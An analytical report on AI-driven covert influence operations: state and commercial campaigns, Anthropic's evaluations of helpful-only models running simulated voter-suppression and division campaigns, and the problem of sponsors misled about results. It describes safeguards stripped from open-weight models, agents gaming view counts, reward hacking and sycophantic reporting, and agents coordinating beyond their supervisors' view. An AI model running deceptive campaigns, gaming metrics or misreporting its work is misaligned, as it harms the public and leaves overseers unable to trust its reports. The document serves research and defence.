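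Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale. It could not confirm how much genuine engagement the operation's accounts drew or how much control the MEK's leadership had. The approval committee and the users' notes about the leadership suggest central direction, but the users did not share account infrastructure or visibly coordinate. A shared agent with the same playbook in every workspace could make people behave alike even if they received few common orders.

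### The campaigns reported in September 2026

The operations that come closest to handing all the work to AI agents did not use Claude. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, a New York Times article of 18 September, that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents on Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of these agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, then filled them with false posts about politics and current events. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from doing this.

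American officials, who spoke anonymously, called the campaign one of the first in which agents based on Chinese models handled every stage. *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), a summary by the Anadolu news agency published in The Express Tribune, says the agents handled nearly the entire process. "Nearly" is safer, because somebody still had to choose the target, set up the models and start the agents.

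*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a fuller reprint of the New York Times article, says that investigators found the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to be state-backed and traced two Israeli campaigns to private companies. It describes the agents' campaigns as crude. Much less is public about the Chinese campaign than about the Iranian one. The Iranian campaign's fake accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians in comments, and spread popular memes and criticism of the Republican Party. The accounts were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers.

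Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, very probably describes the same network. Meta removed it for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the company's term for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. The network originated in Iran and had four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, with about 79,400 followers on Instagram. Its fake personas were activists, students and graphic designers who claimed to live in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran political meme accounts, criticised Republicans, and tagged real journalists and politicians in the hope of joint posts. The identification is an inference from the matching target, period, methods and number of followers.

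The two descriptions differ on the role of agents. Meta does not mention agents in its entry on the network. It attributes the work to operators and notes that AI generated some of the content. Elsewhere in the report, Meta writes that it had not yet seen hostile groups use agentic models extensively at scale.

American officials may have known more than Meta about how the accounts worked. A platform can see logins and posts, but it cannot always tell whether a person or a program decided to publish a post. Or the newspaper's general description, which covers several campaigns, may fit this one only loosely. A small team could run 35 accounts by hand. Until more evidence appears, the follower count shows that Iranian accounts attracted followers in the United States or elsewhere, but not that autonomous agents are good at attracting them.

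The network's 31 Instagram accounts averaged at least 2,500 followers each, so its following did not come from having a large number of accounts. The operators were also trying to reach audiences that other people had already built. The advantage of agents is that they can run many accounts cheaply, which this network did not do, at least on Meta's platforms.

### What Meta found in automated networks

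Meta found some form of generative AI in every covert network that its report describes. The uses ranged from generated profile pictures to experiments with software that produced and distributed content with little human work on each item. Meta regarded these experiments as perhaps the most significant technical development of the period, and The New York Times cited that assessment.

Meta's main example is a commercial operation in Israel that served several clients and targeted audiences in eight countries, including France, Iran, Togo and the United States. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Clusters of automated accounts used AI to write comments that fitted the posts they appeared under, mainly posts by the network's own main accounts. The operators called this system "Mother-Child" and used it to make the main accounts look popular so that platforms would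 show them to more people.

About 248,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram, far more than followed the Iranian one. Meta does not separate real people from fake accounts in this figure, so the figure may overstate the audience. The software worded the comments and the operators created the brands that the comments promoted, so the network was heavily automated even though the operators delegated fairly little to the software. Meta does not name a company behind the network. It may be one of the two Israeli campaigns reported in The New York Times, but it is a poor match for the one whose operator the newspaper named, because the network did not target Israel.

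Detection has so far kept up with the change. Meta found these networks through behavioural signals, technical indicators and links between accounts, none of which requires investigators to recognise machine-written text. The company judges that people, organisations and technical limits still prevent hostile groups from fully automating their work. It expects the next phase to depend more on how fast operations adapt than on how well they write.

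### IntelEye's version of events

The newspaper named the company as IntelEye. Former employees of NSO Group, a spyware firm that the United States has blacklisted, founded it in Tel Aviv in 2023. According to an American security official quoted in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, IntelEye's agents created thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. These accounts replied to posts about Israel's forthcoming national election and published content both for and against the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

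IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, gave a different account in a reply carried by The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to autonomous agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to raise engagement and had little success. He described the project as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and said that IntelEye "does not operate influence campaigns".

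The officials and the company agree that agents controlled the accounts and commented on real platforms. They disagree about where the accounts came from, and so about how much of the cycle the agents completed. If the agents opened thousands of accounts themselves, they got past defences that platforms have spent years building. If IntelEye bought the accounts, people carried out the step at which campaigns most often fail, and nine out of ten accounts still proved useless. It remains unclear which version is right, because the officials may know more than they can publish and the company has an obvious reason to play down what it did.

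The claim that the project was research is also hard to judge, because posting on both sides of an election fits several motives. It could have been a test with no political aim, an attempt to make arguments angrier, or a demonstration for customers who might later want to support either side. Whatever the motive, the comments appeared among real voters before an election, and their readers had not agreed to take part in a test. Nobody has publicly identified a state or other client behind the project, so it is better evidence of what agents can do than of how governments use them.

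### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy, a Chinese company, appears to have planned influence operations that were more personal than mass commenting. *The Era of A.I. Propaganda Has Arrived, and America Must Act*, published by Goldstein and Benson of Vanderbilt University in August 2025, describes the company's leaked documents. The documents set out a system that collects social media data, profiles individuals and produces content tailored to each one through lifelike personas that can adapt as a conversation develops. GoLaxy had profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures.

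GoLaxy denied having built a bot network. The profiles are evidence of preparation, but they don't show that any politician's mind was changed. Company documents also tend to describe products as their makers hope they will work. Without records from a live campaign, it is impossible to tell how many decisions the system makes by itself and how many staff would approve, so GoLaxy is hard to compare with the cases that investigators observed.

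### How well models run simulated campaigns

Anthropic tests whether its own models could run an influence campaign from beginning to end. It gives a model access to simulated social media platforms, with tools for obtaining accounts, posting and tracking results, and tells it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. The simulation bans accounts and limits how often they can act, so the model has to recover from setbacks. In one scenario the model tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it looks for divisions within a population and tries to inflame them. Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests. The fully trained versions refused both tasks.

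Scores rose quickly during 2026. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of an early version of the test, Claude Mythos Preview met 59.5 per cent of 70 criteria in the voting scenario and 42.1 per cent in the other. The model still needed substantial human direction for most steps and was weak at managing networks of personas and coordinating their posts. Anthropic then revised the test and scored each campaign out of 32, so later results cannot be compared with these.

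| Model (helpful-only) | Discouraging voters, out of 32 | Inflaming divisions, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

These figures, from Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.1, are medians of eight attempts at the hardest setting, which uses the most personas and platforms and the longest campaign. Mythos 5.1's scores fell within the range Anthropic associates with its second, higher threshold for harmful manipulation. A model crosses that threshold if it can both run deceptive operations from end to end with less than 10 per cent human oversight and build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

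Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. Mythos 5.1 had come close to the test's maximum score, and its targets were users simulated by Claude. Simulated users cannot show whether a real person would come to trust the model or would still hold a changed belief a month later.

Near the top of its scale, the test also seems unable to separate a fairly capable model from a very capable one, which is Anthropic's own concern. In July 2026 Anthropic judged the helpful-only Opus 5 to be well below the level needed for an autonomous operation, yet in the scenario about divisions Opus 5 scored only 2.5 points lower than Mythos 5.1. The last few points may instead represent the hardest parts of a campaign, but that seems less likely.

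The helpful-only Claude is not publicly available, but the results are still relevant to state campaigns. A sponsor can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, as the Russian network CopyCop apparently did with Llama 3, and would have something similar once open-weight models became as capable. The simulation suggests that planning and persistence would then no longer be the main obstacle. The sponsor would still have to keep its accounts from being removed and get real people to pay attention.

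### Coordination among many agents

Anthropic's test involved one system managing many personas. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Luceri et al., 2025) studied agents that each controlled one account and had to work together. The simulated social network contained 10 agents promoting a candidate and 40 that played ordinary users. The researchers compared three arrangements. In the loosest, the 10 campaigners shared only a goal. In the next, each campaigner also knew which other accounts were on its side. In the most structured, the campaigners discussed and voted on their strategy.

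With more structure, the campaigners interacted more closely, posted more similar messages, amplified posts more nearly in step and spread their hashtags faster. But knowing who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as discussion and voting did. When agents vote on a strategy, a supervisor working for the sponsor can read the plan before the agents act. If they coordinate through many separate decisions to support a teammate, there may be no plan to read, and the supervisor has to learn what the campaign is doing by watching it.

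The same behaviour could also expose the agents, because Meta's investigators look for accounts that repeat one another's messages and act in step. The 40 simulated users are a very small audience, and they are the same kind of software as the campaigners. Studying influence within such a group can show how agents organise themselves, but not how a message will compete with everything else on a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

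Schroeder and colleagues (2026) gave a more alarming account in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in Science. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue common objectives while varying their tone and content, and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight. They worry most about false consensus, because a person who sees the same opinion from many apparently independent people may conclude that most of the community holds it. That impression may influence the person more than any single argument.

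The article argues from existing research and does not report an experiment or an observed swarm. Several parts of such a swarm have appeared in real operations. The commercial network that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 had personas with memories, "Viktor" held live conversations, and the campaigns that The New York Times described in September 2026 had reportedly run with minimal human interaction. No published case shows all of these parts working together on a large real audience. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect of AI-driven campaigns on public opinion as an open question. To create a false consensus, agents would need many accounts that last long enough for the same people to see them repeatedly. Sellek's figures suggest that IntelEye lost the use of most of its accounts before it got that far.

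## How sponsors are misled about what a campaign achieves

Even an honest operator will struggle to tell a sponsor whether an influence operation changed anyone's mind. Suppose half of a country's voters support a policy and a campaign lowers that share by one percentage point, a respectable result. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people would probably miss the change, because its margin of error is about three points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it with the usual statistical test, a pollster would have to compare about 39,000 people who had seen the campaign with 39,000 similar people who had not. Few sponsors could do that discreetly in a foreign country. Prices, scandals and wars also shift opinion during any campaign.

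Sponsors therefore tend to pay for things they can count, such as posts, comments, articles and views. The operator usually does the counting and writes the report. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law: once people have a reason to push a measure up, it stops measuring what it used to.

### What payment by the view rewards

The figures in this example are invented. An operator has 100 hours and earns one cent per view. An hour of persuasion, meaning writing things that strangers choose to read, brings 10 views from real people. An hour spent having the operator's own accounts view one another's posts brings 500 views.

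| Hours on persuasion | Hours on self-viewing | Real views | Views reported | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 |
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 25,500 | $255 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 50,000 | $500 |

Each hour that the operator moves from persuasion to viewing its own content adds 490 reported views and loses 10 real ones. The sponsor's figures therefore keep improving as the real audience shrinks, and the fee is highest when nobody outside the network sees anything.

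Sponsors can be misled without anyone planning a fraud. If a sponsor hires several contractors and keeps whichever reports the most views, the honest ones lose their contracts. An AI agent that tries several tactics and repeats whichever raises the view count can also mislead its sponsor without intending to. Its report may even be accurate, in that the posts did receive the 50,000 views it lists.

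Checking for faked work is a weak deterrent if an operator who is caught loses only the fee. Faking still pays unless the sponsor catches it more than 98 per cent of the time, because a 2 per cent chance of $500 is worth as much as a certain $10. With a further penalty of $4,500, the sponsor would need to catch just under 10 per cent of fakes. That penalty might deter a contractor, but it would not work on an AI agent, which has no money to lose.

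The result depends on fake views being much cheaper than real ones. The 50-to-one ratio is arbitrary, but it is realistic to assume that fake views are cheaper, since most of the campaigns described earlier found few real readers.

### What Soviet-bloc services claimed

Intelligence services had this problem long before anyone could count views. Thomas Rid's *Active Measures* (2020), named after the Soviet term for covert political influence, describes how Soviet-bloc services overstated their successes. The officers who ran these campaigns often reported on them too, and favorable reports helped their careers and budgets.

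*The World Was Going Our Way* (2005), by the historian Christopher Andrew and the former KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin, reports that the KGB claimed to have planted 3,789 articles in Indian newspapers in 1972 and 5,510 in 1975. In 1977 Indian voters voted out Indira Gandhi, the prime minister whom Moscow had supported. The articles may have helped her a little or not at all, and we can't tell which from the totals.

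In the most famous campaign of the period, the KGB spread a story in the 1980s that American military scientists had created HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. After German reunification, two former officers of the Stasi, the East German security service, claimed much of the credit for the campaign's success. Erhard Geissler and Robert Hunt Sprinkle tested this claim in *Disinformation Squared* (2013) and concluded that it was exaggerated. Other historians, using Bulgarian files, have since argued that the Stasi did play a substantial part. The story spread widely, but some of its earliest versions came from the West. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about how much the Stasi contributed, so the Stasi's superiors are unlikely to have known in the 1980s.

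### The Social Design Agency

In September 2024 the US Justice Department published documents about Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that copied the websites of well-known news organisations and filled the copies with false stories. According to Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024), the Süddeutsche Zeitung reported a few weeks later that it had obtained hacked files from inside the campaign. They came from the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company that Meta had publicly linked to Doppelganger in 2022.

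Some of the agency's targets were more ambitious than post counts. *'Engineering Human Souls'*, by the newsletter writer pdjukes, describes a document that defined success in Germany as the far-right party AfD polling at 20 per cent. A parallel paper set the same figure for Marine Le Pen's National Rally in France. The AfD won 20.8 per cent of the vote in the German election of February 2025, and the National Rally won 31 per cent in France's European election of June 2024. Both parties had strong domestic support and would have gained from discontent over migration and prices without any Russian help. Such targets at least measure something the sponsor wants, but the agency could report success without having contributed to the result.

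The agency also counted its own exposure as evidence of impact. Rid, who had seen the files, argued in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself*, an article in Foreign Affairs, that anxious Western coverage gave Doppelganger its biggest boost. The agency could show its sponsors each warning from a government, newspaper or technology company as proof that the campaign was working. On this reading, the agency misled its sponsors in Moscow more successfully than it misled anyone else.

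Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) take the company more seriously in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, a study published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. They agree that some Western analyses overestimated Doppelganger's impact. But according to Lund University's summary of the study, which has the same title, they find that countermeasures did not have the intended effects and that the company exploited them to strengthen its position. In *Weapons of Mass Confusion*, the newsletter writer onepercentrule quotes a report that gives the company's outlook as "Being discovered is success." If the Kremlin mainly wanted Western governments to worry about Russian interference, press coverage was a fair measure of what the campaign achieved, and nobody deceived the sponsor.

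The polling targets favour Rid's interpretation, because an exposé in a German newspaper wouldn't obviously help bring the AfD to 20 per cent. They don't rule out the other interpretation, since a sponsor can want votes and also welcome alarm. The officials' replies would be better evidence of what the sponsor believed than the company's sales material. The agency kept looking for work. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, from the newsletter gnidaproject, describes a later leak that includes proposals for operations against Armenia, Ukraine, Israel and EU countries.

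One estimate of Doppelganger's audience relies less on the agency's word, because Facebook counted the clicks. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) used 480 leaked screenshots of Facebook's advertising dashboard and more than 8,000 advertisements that researchers had already detected. It estimated that the agency's advertisements drew over 123,000 clicks and earned Meta at least $338,000 in the European Union after the EU sanctioned the agency in July 2023. That is roughly 15 clicks per advertisement and about $2.75 per click. A click does not show that anyone believed what they read, and 123,000 is a small number in a union of about 450 million people.

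### Doppelganger in 2026

Meta describes a campaign whose operators, by late 2024, cared even less about their audience. Their advertisements were images with a little text and no links to other websites, and they didn't try to build a following. Meta calls these advertisements "memes to nowhere" and says its systems typically block them before anyone sees them. Meta has an interest in describing its defences as effective, but its account is compatible with CheckFirst's figures, which include an earlier period when more of the advertisements got through.

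In late January 2026 the daily activity stopped for more than a month. It resumed in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. By late May the campaign had returned to France and Germany. After more than a year of blocked advertisements, an operator trying to reach readers would presumably have changed its methods. This one may have persisted because it was paid by the number of advertisements it submitted. But it may also have hoped that a few would get past the filters, and how the Kremlin pays for this work in 2026 is not public.

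The same people also tried other approaches. One network that Meta tied to the Social Design Agency posed as local news brands in the EU and Ukraine, and about 1,300 accounts followed its pages. ANO Dialog, a state-linked organisation that the Moscow city government founded in 2019, combined influence campaigns with opinion polls. A sponsor could in principle use polls to find out whether a campaign had worked, but these often asked emotionally charged, leading questions, and the operators advertised the results as trustworthy statistics. A poll designed to produce a headline is a poor measure of a campaign's effect, and it could easily mislead an official in Moscow who saw only the percentages.

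In the United States, the network promoted favourable articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, while surveying Americans on whether they viewed him positively. This was closer to a real test, but to isolate the campaign's effect the operators would have needed a comparable group of Americans who had not seen the articles, and Meta describes no such group.

### "Dark Clark" and its reports to a superior

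The operators of "Dark Clark", the Russian operation that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unidentified superior about their work. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an earlier, similar case, in which a probably Chinese operation called "Sneer Review" used ChatGPT to draft a performance review of its work.

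"Dark Clark" worked in Latin America, chiefly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Its operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as the education authority in Lima, Peru, and emailed schools telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis during the Second World War and killed Poles and Jews. According to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026), the operators reported that some schools had complied and sent back photographs. NPR found a Peruvian outlet's report that one such event had taken place. A Polish article about the event then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

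*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes fact-checks and official denials that appear to respond to the operation's other fabrications. The table lists the main episodes with the outside evidence for them.

| Country | What the operators did or claimed | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | Tricked schools into holding events featuring Bandera | One event reported in the local press; articles in Peru and Poland; a Polish politician's response |
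| Ecuador | Spread a claim that the government was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine | A fact-check of a TikTok video |
| Bolivia | Released fake audio saying the government was about to cut off water to La Paz | An official denial |
| Argentina | Took credit for a false story about President Javier Milei's dogs and for graffiti against him | Earlier reports linked both to Politology |
| Several | Ran a research centre through an invented director, "Mia Clark" | More than 60 published articles, many with original research |

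So the reports contained real successes as well as inflated ones. OpenAI found that the operators had also taken credit for unrelated events, and it warned against accepting their claims of impact at face value. The Argentine row is harder to interpret. Anthropic places the influence organisation Politology under Russian foreign intelligence, but OpenAI could not determine whether Politology also ran "Dark Clark". The operators may therefore have been reporting their own organisation's work or taking credit for a rival's, and their superior may have been no better able than OpenAI to tell which.

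OpenAI put the operation in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, the highest rating it had given to any operation it had disrupted. NPR attributes the rating to a political figure's public response. The operation spread from an email in Lima to a politician in Poland, but the politician's response does not show that opinion of Ukraine fell in Peru or Poland, and many Poles had strong views about Bandera before the Russian operation began. The fact-checks help outsiders confirm that a falsehood spread, but an operator can also list them as achievements, much as the Social Design Agency did with its press coverage.

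Operators can mislead outside investigators too. In 2024 OpenAI gave a Category Three rating to "Stop News", a Russian operation that seemed to be the work of a marketing company. OpenAI based the rating largely on partnerships the operation had announced with other organisations. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) later reported that these partnerships were probably fictional. If a company that can read the operators' prompts can be misled this way, an official who reads only the monthly summary is even easier to mislead.

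The temptation to exaggerate predates ChatGPT. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI said "Dark Clark" closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. But a detailed, well-written report now takes little effort to produce, so its quality is weaker evidence of the work behind it. Darren Linvill told NPR that these "underlings" were using AI as a shortcut, like many other people, and that it had helped get them caught.

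### Views to order in Malaysia

The commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian politics came closest to the invented operator with 100 hours. Anthropic, which calls the case GTG-84005, linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul technology company that sold access to the platform. Users could use a dashboard to set how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister.

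In this campaign, a user could choose part of the result in advance, whereas operators normally act first and measure the result afterwards. The reported figure therefore showed mainly that the software had carried out the order. Anthropic placed the campaign in Category Two because it found no evidence that the material had reached authentic communities.

Whoever ordered a million artificial views knew they were artificial, so the client was not misled. The client might have wanted the prime minister to look popular, or hoped that a high count would lead X to show the posts to more real users. The figure could mislead someone else who saw it later, such as a minister who receives a chart that doesn't label the views as artificial. There is no evidence that this happened, or that the prime minister knew about the request.

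BBS had its own reason to produce large numbers, because a dashboard with figures in the millions makes a better sales demonstration than one with a few hundred real readers. It promoted the platform as a "military-grade" system for political operations and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

### Would an AI operator report more truthfully?

An AI agent has no pension, budget or contract to protect, so it lacks the motive behind most of the exaggeration described so far, but it can still take a shortcut and present the task as done. Developers improve many models by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a classic failure of this method in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They had trained a program to play a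 boat-racing video game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly. Like the operator with 50,000 views, it earned a genuine score without doing the job. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players but never finished the race.

Even an agent that rarely cheats will probably do so at some point in a long campaign. If, hypothetically, it cheated on one task in 100, with each task independent of the others, it would have a 63 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. A sponsor would find it hard to learn the true rate in advance, because tests on other kinds of work may not carry over to influence campaigns. The sponsors with most to hide will probably prefer open-weight models, often with the safeguards removed. Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily make it less honest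 with its user, but a sponsor would be unwise to assume that its honesty is unaffected.

If agents tell sponsors what they want to hear, their training may be one reason. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues found that five AI assistants of the time tended to give answers that matched a user's stated views. People who compared answers sometimes preferred a well-written one that agreed with the user to a correct one, so training on their judgements could reward agreement over truth. Those assistants are long out of date, so the study explains how the habit can arise but not how common it is in current models.

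The sponsor of an influence campaign could train an open-weight model further and reward it whenever the view count rises. The sponsor wants voters to change their minds, but the training rewards views, so the model could come to favour whatever raises the count, as the boat-racing program did with its score. If the sponsor only gives an agent instructions, no new reward shapes its behaviour, although it may keep habits from its original training.

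The strongest argument for an AI operator, however, is that a sponsor can check its work. A contractor can claim that its staff spent a month winning over German voters, and the sponsor has to take its word or pay somebody to investigate. An agent's software can record each post and reply, along with the account that made it. In the example of the 100 hours, such a log would show that all 50,000 views came from the operator's own accounts, and a clerk could subtract them in an afternoon.

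The clerk could check a random sample of the log instead of reading all of it. If one entry in ten were false, a sample of 30 would include at least one false entry 96 per cent of the time. The sponsor would still need a way to recognise a false entry, for instance by looking for the post on the platform. Checking a sample would be much cheaper than auditing an exile group or a public relations firm.

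A log's reliability depends on who keeps it. Separate software has to record the agent's actions, because an agent that writes its own summary can leave things out, as a contractor can. If a company such as BBS runs the agent, it also holds the log and can decide what its client sees. A sponsor may prefer to keep few records of a covert operation, since a complete log would be damaging if it leaked.

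Even a perfect log records only what the agent did and how accounts responded. It can show that 1,000 real people opened an article, but not whether any of them voted differently. Finding that out would still require the comparison of 39,000 people with another 39,000. An official who proposed the campaign and chose the operator may not want to find out, because they have almost as much to lose from a bad result as a contractor does. They could report the million views to their superiors without opening the log.

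## Operators that act beyond or against their instructions

An operator can report honestly to its sponsor and still do things the sponsor never wanted. Exile groups, contractors and front organisations usually had aims of their own, and their orders left room to pursue them. An order to keep up morale in an occupied country could cover dance music, news bulletins or advice on fighting tanks.

Closer supervision would give operators less room to improvise, but covert sponsors often avoid it on purpose. A written order or a visiting officer becomes evidence if the operation is exposed, so a sponsor that wants to be able to deny involvement sets only a broad aim and provides little oversight.

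### The subversive trilemma

Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), argues that this loss of control is a built-in drawback of subversion, which he defines as secretly exploiting weaknesses in an adversary's system to turn it against its owner. The system may be an institution that a spy joins or a computer network that a hacker enters. He measures such operations by their speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of the work to its effect. Intensity combines the severity of the effect with the number of targets it reaches. Control covers both the system the operator has entered and the resulting effects.

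The trilemma is that improving one variable tends to worsen the other two. Operators that hurry learn less about the target and make more mistakes. Operators that reach more targets give more people a chance to notice them. Careful operators take longer and attempt less. Maschmeyer adds that sponsors can also lose control of the agent, since undercover work may make a spy erratic or disloyal. Software can get out of control without any such strain. The Morris worm of 1988, meant to map computer networks harmlessly, copied itself so widely that it disrupted much of the early internet.

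He tested the theory on five cyber operations against Ukraine, four of which investigators attribute to Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What happened to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Disrupted the commission's computers for several hours | Staff restored the systems from backups before election day |
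| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people | Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours |
| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Shut down a substation; designed to do lasting damage | A programming mistake blocked the worst effects; power returned in 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on a scale that measurably hurt Ukraine's economy | Spread well beyond its intended targets |
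| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Locked data at about 200 targets, reversibly | Spread only as designed |

The last two rows make the best comparison, because the two programs shared most of their code. Sandworm spent twice as long on BadRabbit as on NotPetya and contained its spread, but BadRabbit achieved almost nothing. NotPetya was the only one of the five that Maschmeyer credits with a significant strategic effect, and it was also the one that Sandworm lost control of.

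However, five cases from one conflict are weak evidence for a general law. The 31 months of preparation for the Kyiv operation include the 19 months before the previous blackout, so the two preparation times are not independent. About 65 per cent of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, which casts doubt on the judgement that its makers controlled it, unless they wanted Russian victims as cover. Maschmeyer also found no operation that gained only speed and lost both intensity and control, although one of his hypotheses predicts this pattern.

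Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, accepts the trade-offs but thinks they apply to most military activity, which would make them a poor test for subversion. He would add secrecy as a fourth variable. He also objects that studying operations one at a time misses their cumulative effect, and that a single attack can now reach thousands of organisations. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replies that secrecy is a precondition of subversion, and that larger attacks carry a larger risk of losing control. The exchange did not settle how far the theory extends. Maschmeyer's later book applies the trilemma to Cold War covert action, according to Ewbank's (2025) review, but the 2021 article lists influence operations as a subject that still needed study.

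The trilemma may be weaker in influence operations because being noticed does them less harm. A hacker has to hide the activity until it takes effect, and discovery usually ends it, whereas a propagandist wants people to see the posts and needs to hide only who is behind them. Platforms can still delete the accounts if they notice them.

AI agents clearly improve speed and one part of intensity. A model comes with knowledge of the target's language and politics that a human operator might need years to acquire, and it can run many accounts at once. Maschmeyer expected AI to improve control of large operations somewhat, and also to help defenders. Healey objected that few defenders could afford AI-driven defences. That objection is weaker for influence operations, because the main defenders are rich companies such as Meta.

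As an operation's output grows, its sponsor must spend more on supervision to keep the same level of control. Suppose 1,000 agents each post 50 replies a day. A supervisor who checks two replies a minute for eight hours can read 960 of the 50,000, so reading them all would take about 52 supervisors. The sponsor can hire them and lose most of the savings, check a sample and miss some unwanted replies, or use another model to check the replies. AI therefore eases the trade-off between speed and scale much more than the one between scale and control.

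### The Fighting Group against Inhumanity

In 1948 Rainer Hildebrandt, who had been imprisoned under the Nazis, helped found the Fighting Group against Inhumanity (Kampfgruppe gegen Unmenschlichkeit) in West Berlin. It began by tracing people who had vanished into Soviet camps in eastern Germany. Thousands of families brought it information, which made it valuable to Western intelligence services. The CIA became its main funder.

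The group grew more aggressive, especially under Ernst Tillich, who replaced Hildebrandt as leader. It sent leaflets into East Germany and forged official letters and ration documents to confuse the administration. Some members turned to sabotage. In 1952 East Germany's supreme court imposed its first death sentence on one of them, Johann Burianek, for crimes that included a plan to blow up a railway bridge.

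The group could not easily protect its helpers, many of whom lived in East Germany, visited an office at a publicly known address, and carried material that could send them to prison. The Stasi placed informers inside the organisation. Soviet and East German courts imprisoned hundreds of people connected with it and executed some of them, and the East German government used the trials to present all opposition as foreign terrorism. Many West Germans also turned against the group, which dissolved in 1959.

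How much of this went beyond American instructions is disputed. The historian Enrico Heitzer's long study of the group found close ties between it and American intelligence, which suggests that the exiles were not solely responsible for the sabotage. American officers got the aggressive organisation they wanted. The CIA's direction failed mainly because it gave the group broad licence to harass the East German state without setting a firm limit on what volunteers might risk. The CIA also lacked crucial information about the group that the Stasi had from its informers. The agency could have stopped the group by withdrawing its money, but took about a decade to do so. It had no way to contain the harm to people already in East German prisons.

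### Radio Free Europe in Hungary

Radio Free Europe's Hungarian service was more orderly. Exiles in Munich wrote and read the programmes, and American managers issued policy guidance but did not normally check complete scripts before broadcast. This was deliberate, because the station presented itself as the voice of Hungarians and not of Washington.

An uprising began in Budapest on 23 October 1956. The Eisenhower administration sympathised with it but did not intend to fight the Soviet Union over Hungary. On 27 October the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said publicly that the United States did not see the countries of Eastern Europe as potential military allies. Soviet forces attacked Budapest on 4 November. The fighting that autumn killed about 2,500 Hungarians, and some 200,000 fled the country.

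William Griffith, the station's American policy adviser in Munich, then reviewed 308 scripts from the month after the uprising began. In his memorandum of 5 December, he identified four clear violations of policy and another 16 scripts that distorted the policy or applied it badly, together about 6.5 per cent of the sample.

Three of the four violations involved military advice to Hungarians. One, broadcast on 27 October, told listeners how to supply the rebels and how to fight, and implied that foreign help would come if the resistance set up a central military command. The fourth, a press review on 4 November, reported a British newspaper's prediction that pressure on Washington to send military help would become irresistible if the Hungarians held out for three or four days. The commentator added that Western capitals expected a practical sign of sympathy at any hour.

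Even four violations in 308 scripts could do harm, because a listener deciding whether to keep fighting might act on one sentence about foreign help and forget a week of accurate news. The violations also came when the exiles' loyalty to their own country was strongest and the American managers were busiest, which was when errors could do the most harm.

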